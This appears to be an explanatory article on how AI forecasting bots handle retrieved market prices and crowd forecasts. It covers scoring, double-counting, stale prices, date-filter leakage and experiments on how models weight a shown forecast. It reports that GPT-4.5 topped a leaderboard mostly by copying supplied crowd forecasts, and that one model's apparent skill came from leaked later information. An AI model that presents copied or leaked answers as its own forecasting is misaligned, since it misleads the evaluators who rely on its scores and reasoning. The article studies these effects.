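# Retrieved crowd forecasts and market prices as anchors for AI forecasting bots

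## Forecasting bots, crowd forecasts and how forecasts are scored

A forecasting bot is a program that uses a language model, usually with a search tool, to submit probabilities on questions about the future. Hobbyists, companies and researchers build these bots and enter them in tournaments. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts, ran a tournament from January to April 2026 in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions on topics including politics, economics, technology and sport.

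Before giving a probability, a bot searches for evidence. It finds mostly ordinary news and data, but it can also find existing forecasts, because people publicly forecast many of the same events. These include crowd forecasts, which are probabilities aggregated from many people, and pundit forecasts, which are predictions by named commentators, analysts or institutions, often in words instead of numbers. Crowd forecasts tend to be good, so a bot that finds one can use it to become more accurate, but it may end up adding nothing to the crowd's forecast.

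### From question to submitted forecast

One question in the 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file an S-1, the form a company uses to register shares for sale in the United States, before 15 March 2026. Sixty-five of the bots belonged to Metaculus. They ran different language models on the same prompt of about thirty lines and are simple enough to follow step by step.

The bot first fetches the question's title, background and resolution criteria, which define what counts as a yes. It then queries a search service (for most of these bots AskNews, which specialises in news) and receives a summary of several paragraphs. For the OpenAI question, the summary might cover the company's finances and reported plans to list, along with a betting market's odds on the listing if a journalist had quoted them. The bot pastes the summary into the prompt and attributes it to a "research assistant".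 The prompt contains no instruction on how to use a probability that appears in the summary.

Next the model reasons by following a prompt to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in a no and one that ends in a yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world mostly changes slowly. Here the status quo is that OpenAI files nothing. The model gives a probability on the last line of its answer.

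The bot goes through this reasoning five times and combines the results. Suppose the runs give 12%, 15%, 15%, 20% and 40%. Their mean is about 20% and their median is 15%, so the choice between them matters when one run is far from the others. The bot submits the combined forecast through Metaculus's API. Metaculus requires a comment explaining the reasoning with each forecast and does not allow a human in the loop.

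Bots run the model several times because single runs are unstable. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate bot, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, and reports that in a single run the model may miss a key fact, stick to a wrong base rate, or produce an odd answer by chance. In this system, several agents search independently, each choosing new queries based on what it has already found. A plain average of their forecasts proved hard to beat. When the researchers had another model read all the forecasts and settle on one, accuracy fell because that model gave too much weight to outliers. It worked better to have a supervising agent look for disagreements and run new searches on them. A final statistical step moves the result away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to it. For example, they may give 60% for an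 event with a true probability of 85%.

Averaging reduces the noise that differs between runs, but not the influences they share. In the simple Metaculus design, all five runs read the same research summary, so any market odds in it reach all five.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.70 scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Forecasting 0.50 on every question scores 0.25.

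Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.70 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, the lowest possible for that question. Exaggerating to 0.90 raises the expected score to 0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.50. A Brier score therefore means little unless we know how hard the questions were, and a comparison of two forecasters is fair only if both answered the same ones.

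Metaculus's peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who forecast the same question. According to Metaculus's *Scores FAQ*, each forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and each of the others', multiplied by 100, so a positive score means the forecaster did better than the others on average. The logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds almost nothing to the score if the event happens, but lowers it a lot if the event doesn't.

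The main site averages the peer score over the whole time a question is open. The bot tournament used a "spot" version, which counts only the forecasts standing when the question closes. In both versions, the participants' scores on a question add up to zero, so a peer score depends on how well the other participants forecast. Scoring fifteen points against strong forecasters is a better performance than scoring fifteen against weak ones, and if every participant submitted the same forecast, they would all score zero, however accurate it was.

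### How a crowd becomes a number

Metaculus asks its users for probabilities directly and publishes an aggregate called the community prediction, which is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus numbers each user's latest forecast from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast has about 19 times the weight of the fiftieth. Because the aggregate is a median, one extreme forecast cannot move it far.

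Metaculus illustrates its community prediction with an example that uses plain medians. Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. On the second day Cedar joins with 20%, and the median drops to 60%. After the third day Bailey withdraws, leaving 80% and 20%, and the median drops to 50%. By default, Metaculus leaves bots out of the community prediction. It also hides the prediction when a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not anchor later ones.

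Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. People read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. Levy (2025) explains the incentive behind this reading in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. Someone who thinks the true chance is 70% expects to make 10 cents on each contract bought at 60 cents, and the buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks it is 50% has the same incentive to sell, which pushes the price down.

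Where does the price settle? Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, work this out for traders with logarithmic utility, an ordinary way to model people who dislike risk. A trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q will, at price π, want to hold

x = y (q − π) / (π (1 − π))

contracts. A negative x means selling. In equilibrium purchases and sales cancel, so these quantities sum to zero over all traders. If wealth is unrelated to belief, that happens exactly when π equals the average of the q's. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price becomes an average weighted by wealth, which may be an improvement if people grow rich in these markets by being right.

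How closely a market price matches traders' average belief depends on their attitude to risk. The economist Charles Manski pointed out that if traders are indifferent to risk and stake everything they have, a price of 33 cents is the 67th percentile of their beliefs and may be far from the mean. Wolfers and Zitzewitz treat this as the extreme case. They find that when traders have ordinary risk aversion and moderately spread beliefs, the price is typically within a percentage point of the average belief, with the largest gaps near 0 and 1.

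### Why crowds do well, and where they do not

The usual argument for crowd forecasts is that people have different information and make different mistakes, which partly cancel when their forecasts are averaged. If everyone is wrong in the same direction, the mistakes don't cancel and the average is wrong too.

The Metaculus community prediction has a good record, with an average peer score of 14.8. Metaculus reports that it has ranked in the top ten of the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.108.

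*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) examined the largest contracts on Polymarket, a big exchange that runs on a blockchain. Of 679 yes/no markets, 515 had a price within 25 points of the eventual outcome a week before resolution, and in that group the average distance was about 3 points. The paper calls these markets well calibrated, but it measured how far prices were from outcomes. Calibration means that contracts priced at 60 cents pay out about 60% of the time. Distance from the outcome penalises a 60% forecast even when 60% is the correct probability. The figures do show that most big markets strongly favoured the correct outcome a week early. The other 164 missed by about 55 points on average. They include a contract on a US strike on Iran by 28 February, which traded at 17 cents a week before it paid out.

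Those were the 1,000 busiest markets on the platform, excluding those without a usable result or price. Most markets are far less active. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, reports a median of 47 trades per market on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange. A price based on only a few trades may reflect one person's opinion or outdated information.

Market prices also tend to be too close to 50% when the deadline is distant. Le fits the equation logit(P) = a + b · logit(p), where p is the price, P is the frequency with which contracts at that price pay out, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). When a is near zero, a slope b of 1 means that prices match payout frequencies, and a slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour before a market closes to 1.32 more than a month ahead. The bias is larger in politics than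 in most subjects, and a 70-cent political contract a week from resolution corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Short-term weather prices, by contrast, are too extreme.

Heavy trading does not remove this compression. On Kalshi, the largest political trades took place at the most compressed prices, though Le could not confirm that pattern on Polymarket. The slopes are also a poor basis for correcting prices mechanically, because Le estimates that about half of their variation is statistical noise.

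The community prediction can move sharply when a question has few forecasters, much as a market price can when trading is thin. In the example of Alex, Bailey and Cedar, the departure of one of the three forecasters moved the prediction by ten points without any news. Metaculus also aggregates each question separately, so its probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes may not add up to 100%.

### Evidence that is already an answer

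A news report about OpenAI's finances is evidence about whether the company will file, but the bot still has to judge how much the report should change its forecast. A market price of 15 cents on the same event is already a forecast, and it reflects some of the news that the bot has just read.

In an example from Alur and colleagues, Elon Musk announced on 27 June 2025 that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July. The price of a contract on its release before the end of the year jumped to between 95 and 99 cents. A bot that searched the next day could have found both the announcement and the price, but the price mostly reflected the announcement.

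A bot can count the same evidence twice if it treats a market price as independent of the news it has already read. Suppose an event starts at even odds and a news report justifies raising them to 4 to 1, or 80%. Traders read the report and the market moves to 80 cents. A bot reads the same report and also reaches 80%, but then it sees the price and treats it as independent evidence of equal strength. It multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, and submits 94%. If the traders had only the report to go on, the right answer was still 80%. If some of them knew more, the right answer could be higher, but the bot can't tell from the price how much of it comes from the shared report.

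Alur and colleagues ran their system with and without search, and with and without the market price, on 76 questions from prediction markets. Search alone improved the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085. The price alone improved it to 0.103, about 42% of the gain from search, so the price could replace a good part of what search supplied. The two did not overlap completely, because using both improved the score further, to 0.075. The sample is small, so the 42% is only a rough estimate.

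### Deference, anchoring and copying

Suppose a market trades at 30 cents. A bot would have answered 50% without seeing the price, but it sees the price and submits 33%. The 33% alone is not enough to judge whether this is good forecasting.

It could be justified deference. Perhaps thousands of people trade in this market and the bot has a worse record than such markets on questions of this kind. If past results support weighting the price at 85% and the bot's own estimate at 15%, the answer is 33%. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) treats whether to defer as a decision to make before forecasting. Wang's program checks, among other things, whether a market or crowd forecast exists, whether it is clearly different from 50%, and how much comparable history is available. It then chooses which method controls the forecast. On a question set from October 2025, the program scored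 0.1846, against 0.1876 for the best single method, a gap small enough to be chance. Even so, the idea is sound, because a bot should trust a source as much as the source's record justifies.

The same 33% could be a result of anchoring, which means staying closer to a number one has seen than its value as evidence justifies. For example, the market may have had only a dozen trades, all before yesterday's news, and a fair weighing of the evidence might have given 48%. In that case, including the price in the prompt made the bot's forecast too low.

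Copying is submitting the crowd forecast unchanged or almost unchanged, here 30% or 31%. The term applies whatever the reason for doing so, and copying can be defensible. Alur and colleagues point to an earlier bot that had the market price in its prompt and scored 0.109 on market questions, worse than the 0.096 it would have scored by repeating the price. On Metaculus, a forecaster could also earn decent scores by always following the community prediction, which is why many tournament questions keep it hidden for an initial period. But a copied forecast adds no information to the crowd forecast.

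The accuracy of a single forecast cannot show whether a bot was anchored or deferred with good reason, because luck affects the result in both cases. A blind forecast, made without access to any crowd forecast on the question, helps by showing how far the bot moved. Varying the quality of the source also helps, because a bot that defers with good reason should rely less on a price when the market is thin or the price is old, whereas an anchored bot stays close to it anyway.

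## How crowd and pundit forecasts get into a bot's research

Some bots receive a crowd forecast, such as a market price, from their developers, while others find one when searching for ordinary news. A developer who supplies a price can remove it and see what changes. This is much harder when the price is inside a news article, because the developer may not know it is there.

### Prices that the developer supplies

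ForecastBench scores bots on questions from forecasting platforms and statistical databases. It provides a crowd forecast for each platform question, and its tournament leaderboard accepts bots that use these forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one such bot. Its prompt includes the market price for questions from Polymarket or the play-money market Manifold, and the community prediction for questions from Metaculus. A single setting switches this input on or off. Murphy compares the bot with three others from the top of the leaderboard (Cassi, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B), which also have the crowd forecast in their prompts.

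*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, Prophet Arena, that gives models more information. Every model receives the latest yes and no prices on Kalshi, the trading volume, and a set of news items collected by a separate search model. In both designs the model receives a labelled number, and the developer knows where it came from.

Other bots look up prices with tools. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for Polymarket questions, a model can call one tool for the market's description, end date, current price, trading volume and liquidity (roughly, how much someone could trade without moving the price). Another tool returns the market's prices over the last seven days. Web search is optional. The developer can see from a log of these calls which market the model consulted, and the model can compare the market's wording with its question.

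Murphy's bot can fetch up to 60 days of past prices for Polymarket and Manifold questions. Murphy hoped this history would help the bot judge how much to rely on the latest price, but so far the tool has added nothing useful beyond web search, perhaps because the model cannot interpret the data properly.

Some developers have their bots look for similar questions as well as identical ones. In *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, Metaculus surveyed people who had entered bots in its spring 2026 tournament and compared their answers with their bots' scores. Bots that checked similar questions or markets tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.34 across 41 bots. But the analysis tested 33 features, and this result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Developers who add such a check may also put more work into the rest of their bots.

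### Prices that the bot comes across

An open web search can return a market page even when the query has nothing to do with markets. What the model then sees depends on the search service. Murphy's bot gets up to ten results at a time, and their short extracts go straight into the model's context. The full pages go into files, which a smaller model summarises on request. The main model therefore sees any price in an extract automatically, but sees a price further down the page only if it requests a summary and the summary includes the price.

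A market page can also contain the crowd's arguments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Manifold question on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A bot that found this page could copy both the price and the reasons for it, so its written explanation would look like independent work.

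A developer can catch this by logging the address of every page and checking for market sites. That works less well with search services that answer in prose. Alur and colleagues tested two search providers, and the better one answered the bot's questions directly. If such an answer includes a probability, the developer may have to work out where the number came from.

Forecasts are hardest to spot when they come from news articles. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes a bot that gets its news as article summaries two or three sentences long. Suppose an article about OpenAI's finances mentions that traders put the chance of a stock market listing this year at 40%. The summary may leave this out, or it may keep the 40% but drop "this year" or the date the journalist checked the price. The log would show only the address of a newspaper. To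 find the number, the developer would have to read the retrieved text or run a program that looks for percentages near words such as "odds" and "traders", which would still miss a sentence like "bookmakers have all but ruled it out".

### Which forecasts the search finds

Suppose three platforms run markets on the same event, with prices of 22, 30 and 41 cents. If the market at 41 cents ranks first in the search results and the bot opens only that page, it will treat 41% as the crowd forecast and miss the two lower prices. Search engines rank pages largely by relevance and prominence, neither of which measures forecasting accuracy. Prominence may be a rough guide to quality among markets, since busy ones attract more attention, but there is less reason to trust it among commentators.

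The wording of the query also affects what a bot finds. Murphy shows five runs of the same bot on a single question, all starting from 50%. The runs searched for different things, found different evidence and ended with forecasts that had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A bot that averages several runs may therefore be averaging forecasts that draw on different commentators or markets.

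Alur and colleagues found that the choice of search provider had a modest overall effect on forecasts for ForecastBench questions. When the model chose its own queries, the Brier score was 0.114 with one provider and 0.118 with the other, against 0.123 with no search. They suspect that the weaker provider returned pages with little relevant information. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compared eleven bots that used DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups, and their scores were close enough for the differences to be noise. These results are compatible, because a difference as small as the one between Alur and colleagues' two providers could easily go undetected in a tournament of about 300 questions.

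Many questions have no matching market. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 4,375 (68%) come from databases instead of forecasting platforms. ForecastBench has no crowd forecasts for these database questions. A typical one is whether the number of conflict events in a country will rise above a given level by a given date.

The platforms also cover very different subjects. Of the 914 Polymarket questions in the breakdown, 468 are about sport and three are about healthcare and biology. Of the 722 Metaculus questions, 18 are about sport and 71 are about healthcare and biology. Kalshi looks more like Polymarket, since 76% of the 1,367 events that Yang and colleagues took from it were sports events. These figures describe what benchmark makers collected, which may differ from everything the platforms offer. Still, a bot researching a vaccine trial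 is much less likely to find a busy market than one researching a football match, and it may find only a commentator's forecast.

### Pundit forecasts

Pundits often give their forecasts in words rather than numbers. Suppose a columnist writes that there is "a serious possibility" of the government falling. To use this forecast, a bot has to decide what event the columnist means, what the deadline is, and how likely "a serious possibility" is.

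In the 1950s Sherman Kent, who worked on intelligence estimates at the CIA, found that colleagues who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report had odds in mind ranging from about 20% to about 80%. He later proposed fixed meanings for such terms, with "probable" standing for roughly 75% and "almost certain" for roughly 93%. Newspaper columnists do not use Kent's scale, so a bot that applies it to their columns is guessing. If a columnist calls a government's fall a "serious possibility" and the government survives, a bot that read the phrase as 20% gets a Brier score of 0.04, while one that read it as 80% gets a much worse 0.64.

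Conditional forecasts cause a similar problem. A commentator might say that the government will probably fall if it loses Thursday's vote. If "probably" means 80% and the government has a 30% chance of losing the vote, the chance that it loses and then falls is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. The bot must then add the chance that the government wins the vote and falls anyway. A short summary that drops the "if" makes the forecast look like 80% instead of a little over 24%.

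The best-known evidence on pundits' accuracy comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical extrapolation. The experts whom the media consulted most tended to be less accurate, so a bot that relies on search rankings may retrieve the worse forecasts.

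Alur and colleagues draw similar lessons from the wider literature. Crowds often beat experts, and specialists often forecast poorly even in their own fields. A few people, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, consistently do better than the crowd, but someone who forecasts well in one field may not in another.

All this suggests that a bot should normally give a busy market more weight than a lone commentator. The evidence is less useful for judging institutions. A central bank's inflation forecast comes from models and data that a columnist does not have, so we cannot infer how much to trust it from Tetlock's results for individual experts.

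No published experiment seems to directly test whether language models weigh pundits and markets sensibly. A good test would show a model a market price of, say, 30% and a confident prediction from a named commentator. The researchers would vary the price, the prediction and the commentator's record, and measure how far the model's forecast moved each time.

The closest evidence on how much weight models give to pundits comes from an experiment by Yang and colleagues on 100 events. They gave models market data, news sources, both or neither. With market data alone, the models' forecasts were almost as accurate, on average, as with both. But news sources contain facts as well as opinions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the pundits influenced the forecasts. The models might have ignored pundits entirely, or followed them whenever no price was available.

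### A price for a different question

A bot that cannot find a market on its own question may find one on a similar question. Suppose a market gives a 40% chance that an event will happen within twelve months, and the bot has to forecast whether it will happen within three. Copying the 40% would be a mistake, because it includes the chance that the event first happens after the third month.

A simple correction assumes that the event is equally likely to occur at any time, provided it has not occurred already. The market implies a 60% chance of getting through twelve months without the event. Three months is a quarter of that period, so the chance of getting through three months is 0.6 to the power of 1/4, or about 88%. That leaves a 12% chance that the event happens. In general, if the market gives probability p for a period of length T, the probability for a period of length t is

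1 − (1 − p)^(t/T).

If 12% is right, submitting it gives a bot an expected Brier score of about 0.106, while submitting 40% gives about 0.184. This error is not evidence that the crowd forecast badly, since the crowd may have been right about the twelve months.

The constant rate is only a starting point. The chance within three months may be close to zero if the event depends on an election in month ten, or close to the full 40% if it depends on a court ruling next week. The only firm conclusion from the market is that the three-month probability should not be above 40%, since anything that happens within three months also happens within twelve. To narrow the estimate, the bot needs to know why the event might happen and when.

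The quoted odds may also be for a different event, even when the deadlines match. The earlier question about OpenAI was whether the company would file a registration form, whereas a journalist might quote odds on its shares starting to trade. A company normally files first, so by any given date the filing is at least as likely as the listing. A bot that copied the odds on a listing would tend to forecast too low a probability for the filing. A bot can check for this mismatch if it has the market's full description, but often cannot if it has only a sentence from a news summary.

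### A price from before the news

A price for exactly the right question can still be out of date. Suppose a bot finds an article that quotes a market at 0.60, but bad news has since moved the market to 0.35. If the event does not happen, a bot that copied the old price gets a Brier score of 0.36, while one that copied the current price gets 0.12.

If 35% is the correct probability, the current price has a better expected score than the old one, 0.23 against 0.29. If the event does happen, the old price will score better by luck, 0.16 against 0.42.

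The date of a price also determines how the bot should use other evidence. In this example, the fall from 0.60 to 0.35 means that the news divided the odds by about 2.8. A bot that reads the news and knows that 0.60 is the older price can make the same adjustment and arrive at 0.35. If it wrongly assumes that 0.60 already reflects the news, its forecast will stay too high. If it instead mistakes the current price of 0.35 for an older one, it will count the news twice and end up at about 0.16. Both mistakes are more likely when a summary gives the price without its date.

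Developers can supply stale prices too. ForecastBench records crowd forecasts when it builds a question set, usually ten days before forecasts are due. That delay hardly matters for a slow-moving question, but it matters for a market like the one on Grok 4, which jumped after a single announcement. A tool that fetches the current price avoids the problem, at least for bots forecasting on live questions.

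### Blocking market sites

Developers who want a blind forecast can try to keep market prices out of the bot's research. Alur and colleagues blocked the domains of the largest public prediction markets in experiments that tested their bot, the AIA Forecaster, without market prices. Murphy's bot also has a list of blocked sites, which includes polymarket.com. If the model tries to open a page there, it gets an empty page and an error message. But Murphy blocks these sites to hide outcomes, and the bot's prompt may still include the market price.

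A domain block stops a bot from opening a market's page, but the bot can still find the market's forecast elsewhere. If a technology site had reported that traders gave the release of Grok 4 a 97% chance, the bot could have read the number there. The blocklist may also omit small prediction markets, bookmakers and social media. Search services that answer in prose may repeat a number from a blocked site or from an article about it. The block also doesn't filter out pundits' forecasts.

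The audit by Alur and colleagues does not settle how often this happens, because it looked for information from after the forecast date. A price in an article from before that date would have counted as clean. In their results without market prices, the bot therefore had no direct access to the biggest markets, but it may still have seen crowd forecasts in articles.

Blocking more sites would help a little, but it would also remove useful evidence, because forecasting platforms publish background information and comments with links to sources alongside their prices. Alternatively, a second language model could read everything the search returns and delete any probabilities. This would catch numbers in newspapers, but the model would also have to recognise phrases like "the clear favourite" as forecasts. It could also delete probabilities that are ordinary evidence, such as the historical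 success rate of a certain type of drug trial.

### Why tests on past questions are worse affected

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often test bots on questions whose answers they already know. They choose a past date and try to limit the bot to information from before it. If the limit worked perfectly, the bot would face the same problem as on a live question and might find the crowd forecast from that day, but in practice it may find a later one.

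A market price from after the forecast date can almost reveal the outcome. Mancino and colleagues found that most of the large Polymarket markets they examined strongly favoured the correct outcome a week before resolution. Suppose a bot is meant to forecast as of 1 March, when the market price was 0.40, but its search returns a price of 0.95 from late June. If the event happened, copying the June price gives a Brier score of 0.0025, compared with 0.36 for the March price. The bot would appear very skilled only because it used a price that no forecaster could have seen in March.

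Paleka and colleagues explain why search engines' date filters are unreliable. Publishers update pages without changing the publication date, old articles carry new sidebars and comments, and sometimes the search engine has the wrong date. In one of their examples, a search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page about a Nobel Peace Prize that the committee announced in October.

Pages with live data are a particular problem for prices. Alur and colleagues asked a search provider about shares in the fashion company Tapestry, with a cut-off date of 21 July 2024. The answer included the share price on 23 July 2025, taken from a live display on a financial website. A search can return a prediction market's current price in the same way if the search service reads the current version of the page.

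El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return later information. They collected about 100 pages through Google for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained later information that gave strong evidence about the answer. For 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the shares were higher, at 81% and 55%. These figures cover later information of every kind, so the share that involved crowd forecasts could be small.

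El Lahib and colleagues also tested how such pages affect a model's forecasts. On 93 questions, the model had a Brier score of 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it. The researchers had chosen questions for which at least one page gave the answer away, so the effect on an ordinary set of questions would be smaller.

Careful filtering reduces the problem considerably. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained later information, and removing every result that their checking program flagged barely changed the bot's score. Murphy combines a date filter with a second language model that reads the results and discards suspicious ones. A different model then audited the remaining results and found later information in 1.5% of them. Because a bot reads many results per question, 14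 of the 76 questions on which the bot searched the web still had at least one such result.

Murphy's filter removed 320 of the 341 results that the auditing model considered contaminated, but it also removed 577 (30%) of those the model considered clean.

Some models are also better than others at exploiting leaked information. When Alur and colleagues tried different models in their system, OpenAI's OSS-120b appeared to be the best, with a Brier score of 0.1076 on questions from busy markets, compared with 0.1106 for the market prices. They then found that 17% of the model's news queries had returned later information, affecting 57% of the questions, and called the result a mirage. Choosing a model by score alone would have favored the one that benefited most from the leaks.

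Even if every page a search returns is old, the ranking may reflect later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. They suspect that search engines use people's current interests to rank old pages. If so, a search about an old election could rank the one commentator who predicted the upset above the many who did not. The bot would then benefit from hindsight, even though the commentator's articles would pass a date check.

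Even with search turned off, a model may have learned the outcome in training. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about Manifold questions without a search tool. The large commercial models seemed to be 35.8% better than the small ones, but the gap shrank to 8.9% on questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended.

Researchers can give a bot the price from a particular day by using a market's price history, where each price has a date. Murphy's price tool uses this history and cuts it off at the forecast date. For other web pages, El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching stored copies from the time in question.

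A bot forecasting a live question can't find later prices, because they don't exist yet. Alur and colleagues ran their bot on open markets in August 2025, when nobody knew the outcomes. They blocked the big market sites for this test too, because a search might still have returned the current price.

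## What a language model does with a forecast it is shown

A model shown a crowd forecast in its prompt can respond in four ways. It can ignore the crowd forecast and submit its blind forecast, or it can copy the crowd forecast. It can also average the two, using the same weights on every question. Finally, it can adjust by different amounts, moving most of the way to the crowd forecast on some questions and barely moving on others.

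To tell these responses apart, we need to know what the model would have forecast without the number. The weight on the shown number is the share of the distance that the model moved after seeing it:

weight = (final forecast − blind forecast) / (shown number − blind forecast)

Suppose a model's blind forecast is 0.30. It then sees a market price of 0.60 and submits 0.54. It has moved 0.24 of the 0.30 between its blind forecast and the price, so the weight on the price is 0.8. A weight of 0 means the model ignored the price, 0.5 means it averaged the price with its blind forecast, and 1 means it copied the price. The weight is above 1 if the model moves past the price, and negative if it moves away from it.

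One question isn't enough to tell whether a model is averaging or adjusting, because either can produce a weight of 0.5 on the market price. Over many questions, a model that averages gives the price about the same weight, while one that adjusts sensibly gives it more weight when the market is busy and the price is recent.

Psychologists use the same ratio to study how people take advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports that people who revised a forecast after receiving advice gave a weight of 0.41 to a personal AI and 0.44 to a human expert. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) summarises research showing that people usually give advice too little weight.

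The ratio becomes unreliable when the blind forecast is already close to the shown number. If a model's blind forecast is 0.58, the price is 0.60 and the run with the price shown happens to give 0.55, the weight is −1.5, although the price may have had no effect. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* therefore drops cases where the gap was under five points and cuts off weights at 0 and 1. Averaging several blind runs also helps with language models, since five runs of Murphy's bot on one question had a standard deviation of 20 points.

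Near 0 and 1, the weight a model gives to the forecast it is shown also depends on whether the weight is measured in probability or log odds. A model that moves from 0.02 to 0.11 after seeing a price of 0.20 has moved halfway to the price in probability, but 72% of the way in log odds.

### An early test with GPT-4 and Claude 2

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts that GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models at the time, made before and after being shown a crowd forecast. The 31 yes/no questions came from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Each model answered each question three times. Each answer was a range, and the researchers scored its midpoint.

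In a second prompt, the researchers gave the model the median human forecast and asked it to revise its own as it saw fit. They reminded it that a single forecaster rarely beats the crowd's median, but that crowds are sometimes wrong. The model had to explain how it balanced the risks of giving the crowd too little weight and too much.

Both models' Brier scores improved, from 0.17 to 0.14 for GPT-4 and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Claude 2. But when the researchers averaged each model's first forecast with the human median, the scores were 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2. A fixed weight of 0.5 therefore did better than letting the models decide how far to move on each question. The differences were statistically significant, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, and their test treated three runs on the same question as separate observations, which exaggerates its precision.

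The models moved further when their first forecast was further from the human median, with correlations of 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2. These correlations do not measure how much weight the models gave the median, because a model that always moved a tenth of the way to the median would have a correlation of 1, and so would a model that always copied it.

The study also had no control group in which the models reconsidered without seeing a number, so some of the change could have come from the second attempt itself or from the reminder about crowds. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) includes such a control in an experiment on models that grade answers. One prompt only presented the task as a revision, while another also gave details of an earlier evaluation, including its score. Seven of eight models gave lower grades with the second prompt than with a prompt that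 had neither the revision wording nor the details, and the shift was generally larger than with the revision wording alone.

### GPT-4.5 copies the supplied price

In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was ahead of every other language model on the market questions in the tournament leaderboard of ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, although several newer models had entered. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) explains that GPT-4.5 was mostly copying the crowd forecasts in its prompt.

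GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the crowd forecasts it was shown. It submitted exactly the crowd forecast on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation was half a percentage point. The small deviation is better evidence of copying than the correlation, because a model that added ten points to every crowd forecast would also have a correlation close to 1. Copying worked because the crowd forecasts were accurate, but it revealed little about GPT-4.5's own ability to forecast.

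The crowd forecast that ForecastBench supplies, called the freeze value, is usually ten days old when forecasts are due. A bot that copied the current price would have done better than one that copied the freeze value. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the two on 3,175 resolved questions and found a Brier score of 0.0843 for the freeze value and 0.0767 for the price on the due date.

GPT-4.5 ran without search and couldn't look up the current price, but it could still have allowed for the time that had passed, using only the dates and the fact that the question was still open. Suppose the freeze value is 0.40 for an event that has to happen within 40 days, and ten days later it hasn't happened. The constant-rate formula for shorter deadlines then gives about 0.32 for the remaining 30 days.

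Dominus found that, like GPT-4.5, several leading entries in 2026 submitted many forecasts within half a point of a market price.

### Asking the model to test the price

Can a better prompt get a model to question the price instead of copying it? Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tried this on Kalshi contracts about company earnings calls, in which executives discuss quarterly results with analysts. Each contract pays out if a particular word comes up in the call. A week before Apple's call in July 2025, for example, the contract on "iPhone" stood at 99 cents and the one on "Streaming" at 36 cents. (Both words came up.)

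The researchers tested one model, GPT-5.1, on 856 contracts about 70 calls. The model made its forecasts as of seven days before each call, using the transcript of the company's previous call and up to 100 news items.

The model received the price in two ways. The first prompt had it act as a financial analyst and predict whether the word would come up, giving its reasoning, then a yes or no, then a probability. This prompt included the price among the other inputs, with no advice on how to use it.

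The second prompt described the price as the collective expectation of traders and included the instructions "decide if the market is too HIGH, too LOW, or FAIR" and "when uncertain, lean toward market price". It listed two reasons to disagree with the price: a high price with weak evidence, and a low price with strong evidence.

Finally, the researchers mixed the model's answer to the second prompt with the price:

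mixed forecast = 0.7 × market price + 0.3 × model's forecast

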